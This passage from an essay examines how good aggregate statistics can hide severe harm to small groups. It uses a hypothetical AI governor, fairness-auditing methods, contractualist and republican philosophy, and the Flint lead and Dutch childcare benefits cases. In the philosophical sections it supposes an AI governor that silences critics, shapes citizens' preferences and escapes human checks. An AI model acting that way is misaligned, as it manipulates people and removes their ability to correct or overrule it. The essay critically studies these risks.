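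The statistician can demand stronger evidence by dividing the 5 per cent by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5 per cent or below. But a subgroup's average must then differ from the expected one by almost five standard errors instead of two. A survey of 1,000 people would include about ten of the 10,000 victims. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the victims' average would have to be about 31 points below the expected one, and it is far lower than that. If there were only 1,000 victims, the survey would include just one, whose score would have to be 98 points below the expected average, so the survey could not establish even a 60-point gap.

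Looking only at a few large groups avoids the false alarms but lets serious discrimination through. Michael Kearns, Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Zhiwei Steven Wu call this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018), after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a desired result. Imagine a population of equal numbers of blue men, blue women, green men and green women, and an algorithm that approves applications as follows:

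| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Green | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both colours | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Men and women have the same approval rate, and so do blue and green people, yet the algorithm rejects every blue woman and every green man.

Kearns and colleagues therefore require fairness for every subgroup in a large family, such as all combinations of the recorded traits. For each subgroup g they require

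(g's share of the population) × |overall approval rate − g's approval rate| ≤ γ

where γ is the tolerance. For blue women this is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, a serious violation.

Their auditor trains a model to predict the algorithm's decisions from people's traits, rather than testing the subgroups one by one. If the model can pick out people whom the algorithm refuses unusually often, those people form a subgroup with a violation. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding such a subgroup is as hard as this learning problem, which no known method solves efficiently in the worst case. They find, however, that ordinary learning methods work well in practice. They also describe a way to repair a decision rule, in which the auditor finds the subgroup with the worst violation, a learner adjusts the rule, and the two repeat this until the violations are within the tolerance.

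The number of records this approach needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups. By a standard statistical bound, checking all 59,048 subgroups takes roughly four times as many records as checking one.

However, the formula multiplies unfairness by group size, so harm to a small group again counts for little. Suppose the governor approves every application except those from the 10,000. The overall approval rate is 99 per cent and theirs is zero, so the violation is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. An auditor with a tolerance of 0.01 would pass the governor. Kearns and colleagues have a good reason to weight by group size, since nobody can reliably estimate an approval rate from a handful of cases. An auditor could set a stricter tolerance, but making the tolerance γ ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many records.

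The auditor is also limited to recorded traits. If the governor punishes people for their opinions and the data doesn't include opinions, the auditor can find those people only through recorded traits that correlate with their opinions.

### Counts too small to publish

Even when an office has found the right groups, it may be unable to publish the figures. If a table reports one sick child in a village, the neighbours may be able to work out which child it is. Statistics offices therefore often hide small counts, which is called suppression.

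After lead got into the drinking water in Flint, the State of Michigan published 2016 blood test results for children under six in each ZIP code. The table counts children with at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, which was then the US reference level. In Detroit's ZIP code 48206, 153 of 688 children (22.2 per cent) had levels that high. The table has a zero where no child did, but many entries are asterisks. The smallest count above zero is 6, so the asterisks seem to stand for counts from 1 to 5.

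In ZIP code 48720, 12 children were tested and an asterisk replaces the count. The true share could be anywhere from 8 to 42 per cent, so readers can't tell whether the children there were much safer than those in 48206 or in far greater danger. In an area with 770 tests, an asterisk means less than 1 per cent. Suppressing counts therefore hides the most information where few people live or few children get tested.

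Larger numbers sometimes have to be left out too. In ZIP code 48202, 43 samples taken from a vein were at or above the reference level. The table omits both the number at 15 micrograms or more and the number between 5 and 14, because anyone who had one could subtract it from 43 to get the other.

An office can combine data from neighbouring areas or several years until the counts are large enough, but it may then average a bad street with healthy ones or notice a new problem years late. Adding random noise works no better for such small numbers, because noise of a few dozen people would make a count of three useless.

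Suppression mainly affects outside judges, since the governor would have the original records. An independent auditor with access to those records could announce how many groups fell below a floor without publishing the counts. Residents would have to trust the auditor, because they could not check the result themselves.

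## The case that no outcome statistic can show that everyone is served

Averages, minimums and poverty counts all measure how well off people are. Some philosophers think a government can wrong people in ways that such measures cannot detect. Contractualists ask whether the government could justify its conduct to each person. Relational egalitarians ask whether anyone has to live as somebody's inferior, and republican theorists ask whether anyone is subject to a power that nobody can check. An AI governor could do badly by all three standards while all these statistics improved.

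### The man in the transmitter room

T. M. Scanlon, the best-known contractualist, writes in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025) that an action is wrong only if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Disliking a principle isn't enough to make rejecting it reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that reasonable people withdraw an objection if every alternative would place a greater burden on someone else.

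In the example society, each of the 10,000 could reject a principle that let the governor ruin them so that others could live a little better. Each would lose 50 points under that principle, while nobody would miss out on more than 10 if everyone stayed at 60.

Scanlon's most famous example comes from his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, and Bertram (2006) quotes it in *Philosophers and the World Cup*. Equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has fallen on Jones. It has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, but many people are watching a World Cup match that has an hour to go. His injury will not get worse if he waits.

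If each of a million viewers would lose a thousandth as much as Jones suffers in that hour, their combined loss is a thousand times his, and a utilitarian should let him wait. Scanlon thought the rescuers should free him at once, however many people were watching. He held at the time that the viewers' losses should not be added up, because nobody experiences the total, while Jones suffers all of his pain himself. Each viewer misses a quarter of an hour of football, and none of them could tell Jones that this was worse than his agony. This is one way of taking the separateness of persons seriously.

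Bertram doubts that many people share the intuition, and jokes that some of Harvard's philosophers might rescue Jones straight away.

Contractualists also accept complaints that have nothing to do with wellbeing. Suppose the governor chose the 10,000 by lottery in one version of the example and by race in another. The burdens are the same size in both, but the victims chosen by race can also object that the governor treated their race as a reason to harm them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes not being respected in this way as an extra burden. Comparing the average wellbeing of different races would show who had suffered, but not why the governor picked them.

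### Five swimmers against one

Refusing to add up complaints causes trouble when the complaints are equally serious. In an example based on a 1977 article by John Taurek, the tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. Each swimmer has an equally serious complaint about a principle that leaves them to drown. If complaints do not add up, the five have no better claim than the one and the lifeguard might as well toss a coin, but most people think the lifeguard should save the five.

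Scanlon now agrees, and calls his old ban on adding up different people's claims a mistake. If everyone's reasons count, four of the swimmers cannot be ignored. On his new account, the lone swimmer has to weigh their reason for rejecting a principle of saving the larger number against the reasons of all five swimmers in the other group. One of those five reasons balances the lone swimmer's and four remain, so rejecting the principle would be unreasonable.

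He has also changed his explanation of the transmitter room. The television company has led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match and may have taken their money for it. But that assurance stops binding the company when a man is in agony, just as a promise to meet a friend for lunch stops binding someone who comes across a car crash. Once the obligation lapses, the viewers have no claims to add up, however many are watching. The number of viewers does matter when the company schedules routine maintenance, because maintenance does not release it from its obligations.

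Scanlon admits that he has no general account of which reasons are relevant to which decisions, or of when many small burdens outweigh a few large ones. This weakens the contractualist case against the governor. Ten points of wellbeing is a far more serious benefit than fifteen minutes of football, so somebody has to judge whether giving ten points to each of 990,000 people counts against the ruin of the 10,000.

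### Living as an inferior

In the 1990s many egalitarians thought that justice should remove, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people had not brought on themselves. This view became known as luck egalitarianism, and it is mainly about how much each person ends up with. *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000) summarises it in a reply to its best-known critic, Elizabeth Anderson. She argued that egalitarian movements had always aimed instead to end relationships in which some people dominate, exploit or demean others. In *What is the Point of Equality?*, she wrote that people have a claim to whatever they need to escape such relationships and to take part as equal citizens in a democratic state.

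The governor could raise everyone to 70 but bar one ethnic group from public office and require its members to find a sponsor from the majority before they sign a contract. Even if incomes, health and reported happiness were equal, Anderson would call the society unjust, because members of the group would need other people's permission to do what everyone else does freely.

An AI governor might end some of these hierarchies, since no family or party would hold office. But if it set all policy and people had no say, nobody would be a citizen in Anderson's sense.

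In *Democratic Egalitarianism versus Luck Egalitarianism*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2012) replies that luck egalitarians can adopt Anderson's conclusions on many of the disputed issues without giving up their own theory. They could, for instance, treat social standing as one more good that people should have equally. Rawls's list of primary goods already includes the social bases of self-respect. A statistics office could then ask residents whether officials treat them with respect, or count the laws that give groups different rights. These figures would reveal the sponsorship rule, but someone would first have to realise that standing was worth measuring.

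### Kind masters

A slave whose master never interferes may do much as they like, but only because the master allows it. Philosophers in the republican tradition say such a person is unfree. *Digital Domination* (2025) contrasts this view of liberty with two more familiar ones, the absence of interference and self-mastery, and applies it to the unaccountable power behind today's algorithms.

The philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to revive the republican idea. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he prefers to speak of "independency" on the will of another because "independence" suggests that a free person needs nothing from anyone. A patient who relies on a public hospital isn't self-sufficient, but is unfree in Pettit's sense only if some official could turn them away at will.

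Suppose everyone scores 70 in two societies, but courts and voters can overrule the AI governor in one and nothing can in the other. If both governors have made the same decisions so far, every outcome statistic is the same. These statistics can't show whether people are dominated, because that depends on what the governor could do and they record only what has happened.

Robert Sparrow applies this argument to superintelligent AI in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. Even if engineers made such a system benevolent, it could still interfere in people's choices without regard to their interests, and people would live like the pets of a kind owner. He writes that "benevolence is not enough" and thinks a concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

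Another solution would be to put checks on the system, but voters and judges can restrain a human ruler partly because they can usually work out what the ruler is doing. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, points out that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. Rost lists non-domination among six conditions for acceptable authority and finds that this condition fails if the gap in ability is large and permanent.

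The republican view faces three objections. A large and united enough majority could overpower anyone, so strictly speaking nobody has ever been safe from the will of others, and republicans have to say how much protection is enough. If a governor could cure most diseases but its citizens could not control it, many sick people would probably accept the loss of freedom. A utilitarian can also treat unchecked power as a risk, by multiplying the harm it might do by the probability of that harm. Sparrow would answer that people who depend on a superior's goodwill lack freedom even if that goodwill lasts.

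Pettit also defends his view against a critic from the relational side, who would replace non-domination with non-subordination, the ideal of having no other individual as master. It is unclear whether a machine counts as an individual. If it does not, people under an AI governor might have no master by this test and still be helpless against it.

### Prosperous dissenters

Dissenters are the hardest case for any measure of welfare. Suppose the governor has brought all one million people to a welfare score of 70, and 1,000 of them want to criticise it in public. The governor deletes what they write and closes their meetings, but lets them keep their homes, jobs and doctors.

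If they get used to this and stay at 70, the mean and the minimum are both 70, the Gini coefficient is zero and nobody is below any plausible poverty line. If they each lose 5 points, the mean falls by 0.005 and the minimum falls to 65, which is still higher than anyone's score when the governor took over. Giving extra weight to the worse-off makes almost no difference because there are so few of them. Comparing dissenters with everyone else would show a gap of 5 points, but the office could do this only if it kept a list of dissenters.

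A contractualist would say that each critic could reject a principle that lets a government silence its critics, and so could people who have never criticised anything. Scanlon stresses that people have reason to want security as well as good treatment. In the case of privacy, they want justified confidence that nobody will intrude on them, as well as no intrusions. By the same reasoning, silencing 1,000 people takes security from the whole million, because anyone who later has a complaint will know what happens to those who voice one.

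Utilitarians usually answer that silencing critics does long-run damage that will eventually appear in the figures. Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, since newspapers and elections force governments to respond. This argument is strong for human governments but weaker for an AI governor that could learn about a failed harvest from satellites and market prices and wanted to prevent famine without being pressured to. The utilitarian would then have little objection to silencing dissenters except that the dissenters dislike it.

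### Contentment that proves little

Reported happiness can also mislead because people who have never had much, or who see no hope of change, often lower their expectations until they want roughly what they can get. Philosophers call the resulting desires adaptive preferences, and Sen and Martha Nussbaum have made them central to their case against judging lives by satisfaction. One of Sen's examples is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in India.

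Suppose the 10,000 in the example society adapt in this way and report 50 when their lives are at 10. The reported mean is 69.8 instead of 69.4, a small error. But the reported minimum rises from 10 to 50, and no one is reported below a poverty line of 40. Adaptation therefore distorts the measures meant to protect the worst-off more than it distorts the mean.

An AI governor could make the problem worse by shaping what people want. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped create. A governor that ran the schools and recommended the news could raise a generation to find obedience meaningful, and they might be sincerely happy. Following Sen and Nussbaum, Ruan would look at what people are able to do and be, including whether they have real options, can refuse or leave, and can change their minds about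 what they want.

Overriding what people say about their own lives is risky too. An official who decides that a contented religious minority has merely adapted to its circumstances may use that judgment as an excuse to ignore its wishes. Measures of health or schooling don't require anyone to judge whether contentment is genuine, but they would not show that a healthy, well-educated population had learned never to object.

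### Counting violations and ranking complaints

Statisticians can count wrongs as well as wellbeing. Human rights organisations already count political prisoners and jailed journalists, and similar figures would expose a governor that locked up its critics. But a governor that everyone fears doesn't need to jail anyone, so a very harsh governor may have the lowest count.

Counting legal protections partly solves this. An observer can record whether the law permits criticism, whether courts can overrule the governor and how often they have done so. These figures describe institutions rather than outcomes, so republicans can accept them without giving up their claim about outcome statistics. Adding up rights violations also creates a problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights". A governor that wanted only to minimise the total would frame one innocent person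 if this prevented two other wrongful convictions.

Defenders of counting numbers also reply that a government with a limited budget has to rank complaints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case by Parfit in which Blue and a million other people will all die at 30. One option lets Blue live to 70 and does nothing for the others. Another lets everyone live to 35. Blue would lose 35 years under the second option, while each of the others would lose five under the first. If complaints may only be compared one person at a time, Blue should get the extra decades. Parfit thought this clearly false, since the others would together lose five million years of life.

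### Limited aggregation

Alex Voorhoeve has tried to combine the two approaches. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two common beliefs. Saving a large enough number of people from being permanently bedridden can matter more than saving one life, but sparing people a very minor harm never can, however many there are. His view, which he calls "Aggregate Relevant Claims", has five parts:

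1. Everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim.
2. Claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more a person would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
5. The right choice satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

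The fourth part needs a test of which claims are strong enough. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) asks whether a person could permissibly put their own claim first. Someone with a single dose of medicine may use it to avoid becoming paraplegic even if a stranger dies as a result, so paraplegia is relevant to a death. A mild headache is not relevant, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid one.

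He also reports an online survey in which 532 people judged whether preventing enough cases of paraplegia, or enough headaches, could take priority over saving one young adult's life.

| Enough cases of paraplegia? | Enough headaches? | Views that give these answers | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Limited aggregation | 63.9% |
| No | No | Maximin | 31.2% |
| Yes | Yes | Utilitarianism, standard prioritarianism | 4.1% |
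| No | Yes | None of these | 0.8% |

Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve warns that they probably aren't representative even of philosophers. Still, very few accepted the answers that follow from adding everything up.

His account covers public help with natural harms, so suppose a disease has brought the 10,000 down to 10 while everyone else stays at 60. The governor can either bring the 10,000 back to 60 or raise each of the other 990,000 to 70. If a person at 60 may not take ten extra points for themselves when they could rescue a stranger from 10, the claims of the 990,000 are irrelevant, and the governor must rescue the 10,000, even if there were only one victim. If the person may take the points, the governor must weigh a gain of 9.9 million points for the 990,000 against a gain of 500,000 for the 10,000. It would then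 help the 990,000 unless the points of the 10,000 counted about 20 times as much.

So the whole verdict depends on one moral judgement that people disagree about. Ruin seems far more serious than a modest improvement to a decent life, yet many people think it permissible to spend money on a holiday when the same money could have saved a stranger's life.

Joe Horton has argued that every view of this kind faces a fatal dilemma, which Hart sets out and answers in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. Some versions can reverse their verdict when claims are added to both sides, even if the winning side gains more. Suppose a claim is relevant if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest claim on the other side. One claim of strength 40 then loses to a hundred claims of strength 10, which add up to 1,000. Now add a claim of 99 to the losing side, and claims of 100 and 30 to the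 winning side. The hundred small claims are no longer relevant, so the side that was losing now wins by 139 to 130. Other versions avoid this, but under them two groups that each lose to a rival group can win when they are combined against both rivals. Hart denies that these results are fatal, but they would at least make a governor's decisions hard to explain to the people who lost.

### A score beneath floors

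Other proposals keep a single score but forbid the governor to raise it in certain ways. Ruan, at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, develops one such proposal for an economy in which AI can do much of the valuable cognitive work. Evaluators would first profile each affected group on measures such as health, finances, relationships and agency. They could then combine the profiles into a score for a particular decision, but a good score could not excuse a breach of any minimum standard.

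Ruan names four kinds of floor:

- Basic floors protect health, material security and freedom from severe isolation or distress.
- Agency floors protect people from manipulation and guarantee meaningful consent, a way out and an appeal to a human.
- Distributional floors stop a programme from treating severe harm to a minority as negligible beside small gains for many.
- Planetary floors protect natural systems that money cannot replace.

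Ruan deliberately gives no equations. One way to write the idea down is

maximise W, provided that hᵢₖ ≥ fₖ for every person i and every dimension k

where W is the score, hᵢₖ is how person i fares in dimension k, and fₖ is the floor for that dimension. Unlike a floor under wellbeing alone, this can protect a prosperous dissenter, provided that one of the dimensions is freedom to criticise the governor. Ruan's agency floors do not mention that freedom, but a separate ban on violating rights could cover it.

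Ruan would also allow steep penalties in place of hard floors. The results can be very different, because a fixed penalty per victim can protect a large minority without protecting a small one. In the example society, the governor raises the total by 9.4 million points and ruins 10,000 people, so a penalty would have to exceed 940 points per victim to stop it. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the governor would leave everyone at 60. But if it could get the same gains for everyone else by ruining only 1,000 people, the total would rise by about 9.9 million, or 9,940 points per victim, and it would ruin them despite the penalty.

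Hard floors protect a single person, but they can conflict. Quarantining someone with a dangerous infection may breach that person's agency floor, while leaving them free may breach a neighbour's health floor. Ruan says that no formula can settle where the floors should be set and that they need democratic, professional and local justification.

A republican would add that the governor must not be able to change the floors. If it could lower one whenever it liked, the people protected by that floor would still depend on the governor's goodwill. Someone else would need the power to set the floors, inspect the records and stop the governor when it breached one.

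## Whether good totals have hidden serious harm: Flint and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

An invented society can show only that good totals could hide serious harm, so this section turns to two real cases. In Flint, Michigan, lead got into the drinking water while the official lead figure stayed within the legal limit. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, during years when the World Happiness Report ranked the country among the world's ten happiest. We know about both cases because somebody eventually exposed them, so they are poor evidence of how often such harm occurs. But they are documented well enough to check which measures would have detected the harm and who had the data to compute them.

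### A city run for its budget

Flint had about 99,000 residents in 2014, most of them Black, and was the second poorest American city of its size. Michigan's governor had put it under emergency managers, appointed officials who took over the powers of the elected mayor and council to fix the city's finances. To save money, the managers stopped buying treated water from Detroit and switched the city to the Flint River in April 2014. The journalist Robert Langkjær-Bain reports in *The murky tale of Flint's deceptive water data* that they expected to save roughly $5 million over two years, which is about $25 per resident per year.

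An official task force later found that emergency managers, "not locally elected officials", had made this choice, according to MIRS News Service's *Flint task force slams EM law, all levels of government* (2016). Bridge Michigan's *Flint report offers damning verdict* says the managers also stayed with the river while residents complained about the water's taste, smell, colour and effects on their health. Flint had no AI system in charge, but its managers resembled an AI governor in that residents could not vote them out and their superiors judged them mainly on a number.

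The river water was naturally high in chloride, which corrodes pipes, and the city didn't add the chemicals that utilities normally use to prevent this, so lead from old pipes and solder got into the water. Governments have since spent hundreds of millions of dollars on repairs and help for residents. Even in purely financial terms, the switch cost more than it saved, though the first year's accounts didn't show this.

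### The tolerated tenth

The federal Lead and Copper Rule of 1991 requires a city to test tap water from a sample of the homes most likely to have lead. The city must act if more than 10 per cent of the samples contain over 15 parts per billion (ppb) of lead, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (1996). It may have to warn residents, treat the water to reduce corrosion and replace lead pipes.

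Officials usually express this as a 90th percentile. eCFR's *General requirements and action level*, the current online text of the rule, gives the steps:

1. Put the results in order from lowest to highest and number them.
2. Multiply the number of samples by 0.9.
3. Find the sample with that number. Its lead level is the 90th percentile.

With 100 samples, the 90th percentile is the 90th reading, counting from the lowest, so the ten highest readings don't affect whether a city complies. A city would comply if 90 taps had no lead and the other ten had 10,000 ppb.

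The percentile is still a reasonable way to detect corrosion across a whole system. A single high reading may come from one old fitting, and nearly every large city has such a fitting somewhere, so a limit on the highest reading would trigger expensive work almost everywhere. Because cities should test the riskiest homes, the ignored tenth of readings should also represent much less than a tenth of all homes. But people tend to read compliance as proof that the water is safe, and compliance doesn't show that for a family in the ignored tenth.

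### Seventy-one samples, then sixty-nine

In the first half of 2015 Flint collected 71 samples. Eight of them, or 11.3 per cent, were above 15 ppb, so the city had to act. The Michigan Department of Environmental Quality then told the city to remove two of the eight, at 20 and 104 ppb. That left six out of 69, or 8.7 per cent, and the city passed.

The statistician Rick Wicklin lists all the readings in SAS's *Quantiles and the Flint water crisis* (2017), so anyone can try other measures on them. The weighted average in the table is a power mean, like the equally distributed equivalent, but it uses q = 2 to give more weight to high readings instead of low ones.

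| Measure (ppb unless stated) | All 71 samples | Without the two |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| Weighted average | 16.1 | 10.2 |
| 90th percentile | 18 | 13 |
| Share of samples above 15 ppb | 11.3% | 8.7% |
| Highest reading | 104 | 43 |

(Langkjær-Bain gives the percentiles as almost 19 and 12, because statisticians have several ways of handling a rank that isn't a whole number.)

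In both columns, the mean is far below 15 and the highest reading is far above it, so removing two samples would not have helped a city that had to report its worst tap. The weighted average crosses 15 between the columns, as the percentile does, but its change comes almost entirely from one house.

The department may have needed to remove only one sample, although most accounts suggest it had to remove both. Michigan Public's *How dropping two of Flint's lead test numbers changed things* (2015) calculated that removing one would have left the percentile at 15.5, halfway between the 63rd reading (13) and the 64th (18) and still over the limit. But seven of the 70 remaining samples would have been over the limit, which is exactly 10 per cent. The rule requires action only above 10 per cent, so if it is read literally, Flint would have passed with one sample removed.

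The department denied wrongdoing. It said that the home with 104 ppb was disqualified because it had a water filter, and that the sample with 20 ppb came from a business. But filters remove lead, so such a high reading from a filtered tap was a reason to investigate. Elin Betanzo, a former federal Environmental Protection Agency official, argues in Michigan Public's *Expert says Michigan officials changed a Flint lead report* that any high reading should count once someone has taken the sample. Barry Nussbaum, once the agency's chief statistician, told Langkjær-Bain that there may also be "inliers", low readings with the same defects that nobody thinks to question.

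Even the 69 remaining samples did not show that the water was within the limit, because Wicklin's 95 per cent confidence interval for their 90th percentile runs from 8 to 43 ppb.

### The same statistic in other hands

Marc Edwards, a water expert at Virginia Tech, thinks the choice of homes mattered more than the deletion, which is the most famous part of the story. The city claimed to have tested homes with lead pipes but later admitted that it did not know which homes had them. It also told residents to run the tap for at least five minutes before letting the water stand overnight, which can wash lead out of the pipes. The bottles it supplied had necks so narrow that people had to fill them slowly.

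Edwards had become involved because LeeAnne Walters, a mother of four whose tap had produced the 104 ppb reading, sent him a sample. It contained 13,200 ppb of lead, enough to count as hazardous waste. Residents and Virginia Tech then handed out 300 test kits and got 271 samples back. Almost 17 per cent of the samples (45) were above 15 ppb, and the 90th percentile was 26.8 ppb.

The residents used the same statistic as the state and reached the opposite result. Their sample was also biased, since people who suspect their water are more likely to volunteer. But the official rule calls for testing the riskiest homes, and the volunteers had no list of lead pipes, so Langkjær-Bain wonders how much worse the results from a proper sample would have been. In this case the threshold worked once people outside the government collected the data.

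Other American utilities may also have made their lead results look better than they were. UMass Amherst's *Questionable Lead Reporting for Drinking Water Virtually Vanished After Flint Water Crisis* summarises a study by Tihitina Andarge, David Keiser and two colleagues of lead reports from 2011 to 2020. Before the crisis, about 3 per cent of medium-sized water systems and 0.5 per cent of small ones reported a figure rounded exactly to the federal threshold, more than chance would plausibly produce. Afterwards, such reports almost disappeared. The economists do not allege deliberate fraud, but the timing suggests that outside attention changed what utilities reported.

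### Addresses and ZIP codes

Michigan also had records of lead in children's blood. Its health department analyzed them by ZIP code and concluded that the new water had made no noticeable difference.

Richard Sadler, a geographer who worked with the Flint paediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha, explains the mistake in The Conversation. A third of the homes with a Flint ZIP code are outside the city and never received its water. If the children tested were spread out like the homes, then

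ZIP-code rate = ⅔ × rate in the city + ⅓ × rate outside

and any rise inside the city shrinks by a third, which makes it harder to tell from chance. Only two of the ZIP codes lay completely within the city, while another contained very few city homes.

Sadler instead mapped each child by street address. *Elevated Blood Lead Levels in Children* (Hanna-Attisha, LaChance and colleagues, 2016) compared children under five in 2013 and 2015. The share with elevated blood lead (at least 5 micrograms per decilitre) rose from 2.4 to 4.9 per cent in Flint. It rose from 4.0 to 10.6 per cent in the neighbourhoods with the most lead in their water, and didn't change significantly outside the city. The increases were largest in poor neighbourhoods.

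These comparisons between groups worked because the boundary between the groups followed the water pipes. The state held the children's addresses, so it could have drawn the same map. An internal analysis in July 2015 had already found unusually high blood lead levels in the summer of 2014. The task force concluded that the department's failure to analyse and understand its own data in time had prolonged the crisis, according to Michigan Public's *Flint task force report says Gov. Snyder relied on bad information* (2016). Officials acted quickly once outsiders had published. According to the Michigan Civil Rights Commission's *Flint Water Crisis Report*, Hanna-Attisha presented her results on 24 September 2015, the department confirmed them on 1 October, and Flint went back to Detroit's water on 16 October.

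Comparing the wrong groups would have been reassuring. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) repeated the analysis for the area that actually received Flint's water. Kennedy, Yard and colleagues (2016), in *Blood Lead Levels Among Children Aged <6 Years*, give these shares of tests with elevated lead:

| Period | All children | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|---|
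| Year before the switch | 3.1% | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| April 2014 to January 2015 | 5.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| January to October 2015 | 3.9% | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| After the return to Detroit's water | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.8% |

The rate for Black children almost doubled after the switch, yet the gap between Black and white children vanished. An inspector who checked only for a racial gap in 2014 would have found none. The harm is visible only in a comparison with the year before.

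### How large was the harm?

Hernán Gómez, a toxicologist and paediatrician who treats children in Flint, thinks people have exaggerated the rise. Mostafavi's *Study Examines Blood Lead Levels of Flint Children* describes his team's analysis of 15,817 blood samples from 2006 to 2016. The average lead level was 2.33 micrograms per decilitre in 2006, 1.19 in 2014 and 1.3 in 2015. There was a similar rise between 2010 and 2011, for no known reason. While the city used river water, 3.7 per cent of Flint's children had lead levels above the reference level, compared with 7.5 per cent in Detroit and 8 per cent in Grand Rapids.

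Gómez and Kim Dietrich put the rise at 0.11 micrograms in a newspaper article, which Mother Jones' *Finally* (2018) quotes at length. They argued that the rise was statistically indistinguishable from random variation and that it was unfair to call the children "poisoned", partly because the label might stigmatise them. Lawrence Reynolds, a Flint paediatrician who sat on the task force, defended the word. In Michigan Public's *Pediatrician says "poisoned" is an accurate description of what happened to Flint* (2018), he objected that the reanalysis left out many factors that affect health.

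Hanna-Attisha replied that the 2016 figures fell largely because doctors had raised the alarm, the city had changed its water and residents had received filters. The World Socialist Web Site (2018) quotes her as adding that with a poison that has no safe level, "even one child is too many". Hanna-Attisha, Lanphear and Landrigan (2018), in *Lead Poisoning in the 21st Century*, compare the sceptics to science deniers, which seems harsh, since Gómez accepts that the exposure was unacceptable.

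Much of this dispute is about which measure to use. A mean that rises by 0.11 could reflect a rise of 0.11 in every child, or a rise of 2.2 in one child out of twenty. Gómez also compares 2015 with earlier years, whereas his critics compare it with what would have happened if Flint had stayed on Detroit's water. Children's blood lead levels were already falling across the country. *Did a Nocebo Effect Contribute to the Rise in Special Education Enrollment* reports that the share of Flint children with elevated levels fell from 5.42 per cent in 2011 to 1.85 per cent in 2019, despite the crisis. A governor who inherits such a trend can do damage and still report better figures than a decade earlier.

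Estimates of the size of the rise also vary. *Leaded aviation gasoline exposure risk and child blood lead levels* cites a study of over 21,000 samples from Flint's county, designed to isolate the effect of the water, which estimated that effect at 0.35 to 0.45 micrograms, three or four times Gómez's figure. Season also matters, because children's blood lead rises in warm months, and nearly four fifths of the tests in the first months after the switch were from summer or autumn, compared with about half in the year before. When Kennedy and colleagues adjusted for season and age, the increase in the odds of an elevated result fell from 65 to 46 per cent but remained statistically significant.

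If the tested children were typical, the CDC's figures suggest that about 180 more children than before were above the reference level at the peak, which is fewer than the publicity implied. But blood tests are a poor measure of children's exposure, because lead leaves the blood quickly and doctors usually test children at an age when they no longer drink formula made with tap water. Cambri, Goldsworthy and colleagues (2024), in *FLINT TOOTH FAIRY (FLINT ASSESSMENT OF IN-UTERO AND AT-RISK YOUNG)*, therefore plan to measure lead in children's shed milk teeth instead.

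No lead statistic could have shown all the harm. An outbreak of Legionnaires' disease killed 12 people in the area in 2014 and 2015, and many researchers think the change in water source contributed to it.

### Flint's readings in 2026

Flint's 90th-percentile lead level was 3 ppb for January to June 2026, and workers removed the last known lead pipe in active use on 31 July. *Governor Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon and state officials mark milestone* (2026), from Michigan's environment department (EGLE), reports that workers dug at almost 32,000 properties and replaced roughly 11,600 lead pipes, at a cost of about $140 million.

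This is much lower than the 20 ppb that the State of Michigan recorded for early 2016. But the new figure comes from 61 sites, so about six readings could still be at any level. A year earlier, EGLE's *Flint water system marks ninth year of compliance* (2025) also reported 3 ppb, along with some churches and businesses that were still over the limit because water stands too long in their old plumbing.

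Michigan lowered its lead limit to 12 ppb in 2025, and utilities across the country must comply with a federal limit of 10 ppb by November 2027. The new federal rule also prevents some of what went wrong in Flint. A city with enough sites with lead pipes may no longer mix in results from safer homes, and it must use the higher of two readings at each of those sites. The worst tenth of samples can still contain any amount of lead without putting the city over the limit.

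### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

More than half a million Dutch households receive a childcare benefit each year. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on what parents expect to earn and how much childcare they expect to use, and settles the difference later. The benefit covers almost all of the poorest parents' costs, but they must pay a small share themselves.

For years the authority applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which a parent who could not prove that they had paid their full share lost the whole year's benefit. A mother who received €12,000 but had no receipt for €400 of her own contribution would owe the full €12,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Officials could also attribute a debt to intent or gross negligence, which ruled out an ordinary payment plan. Because poorer parents received larger benefits,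 they faced the largest debts under this rule and were the least able to repay them.

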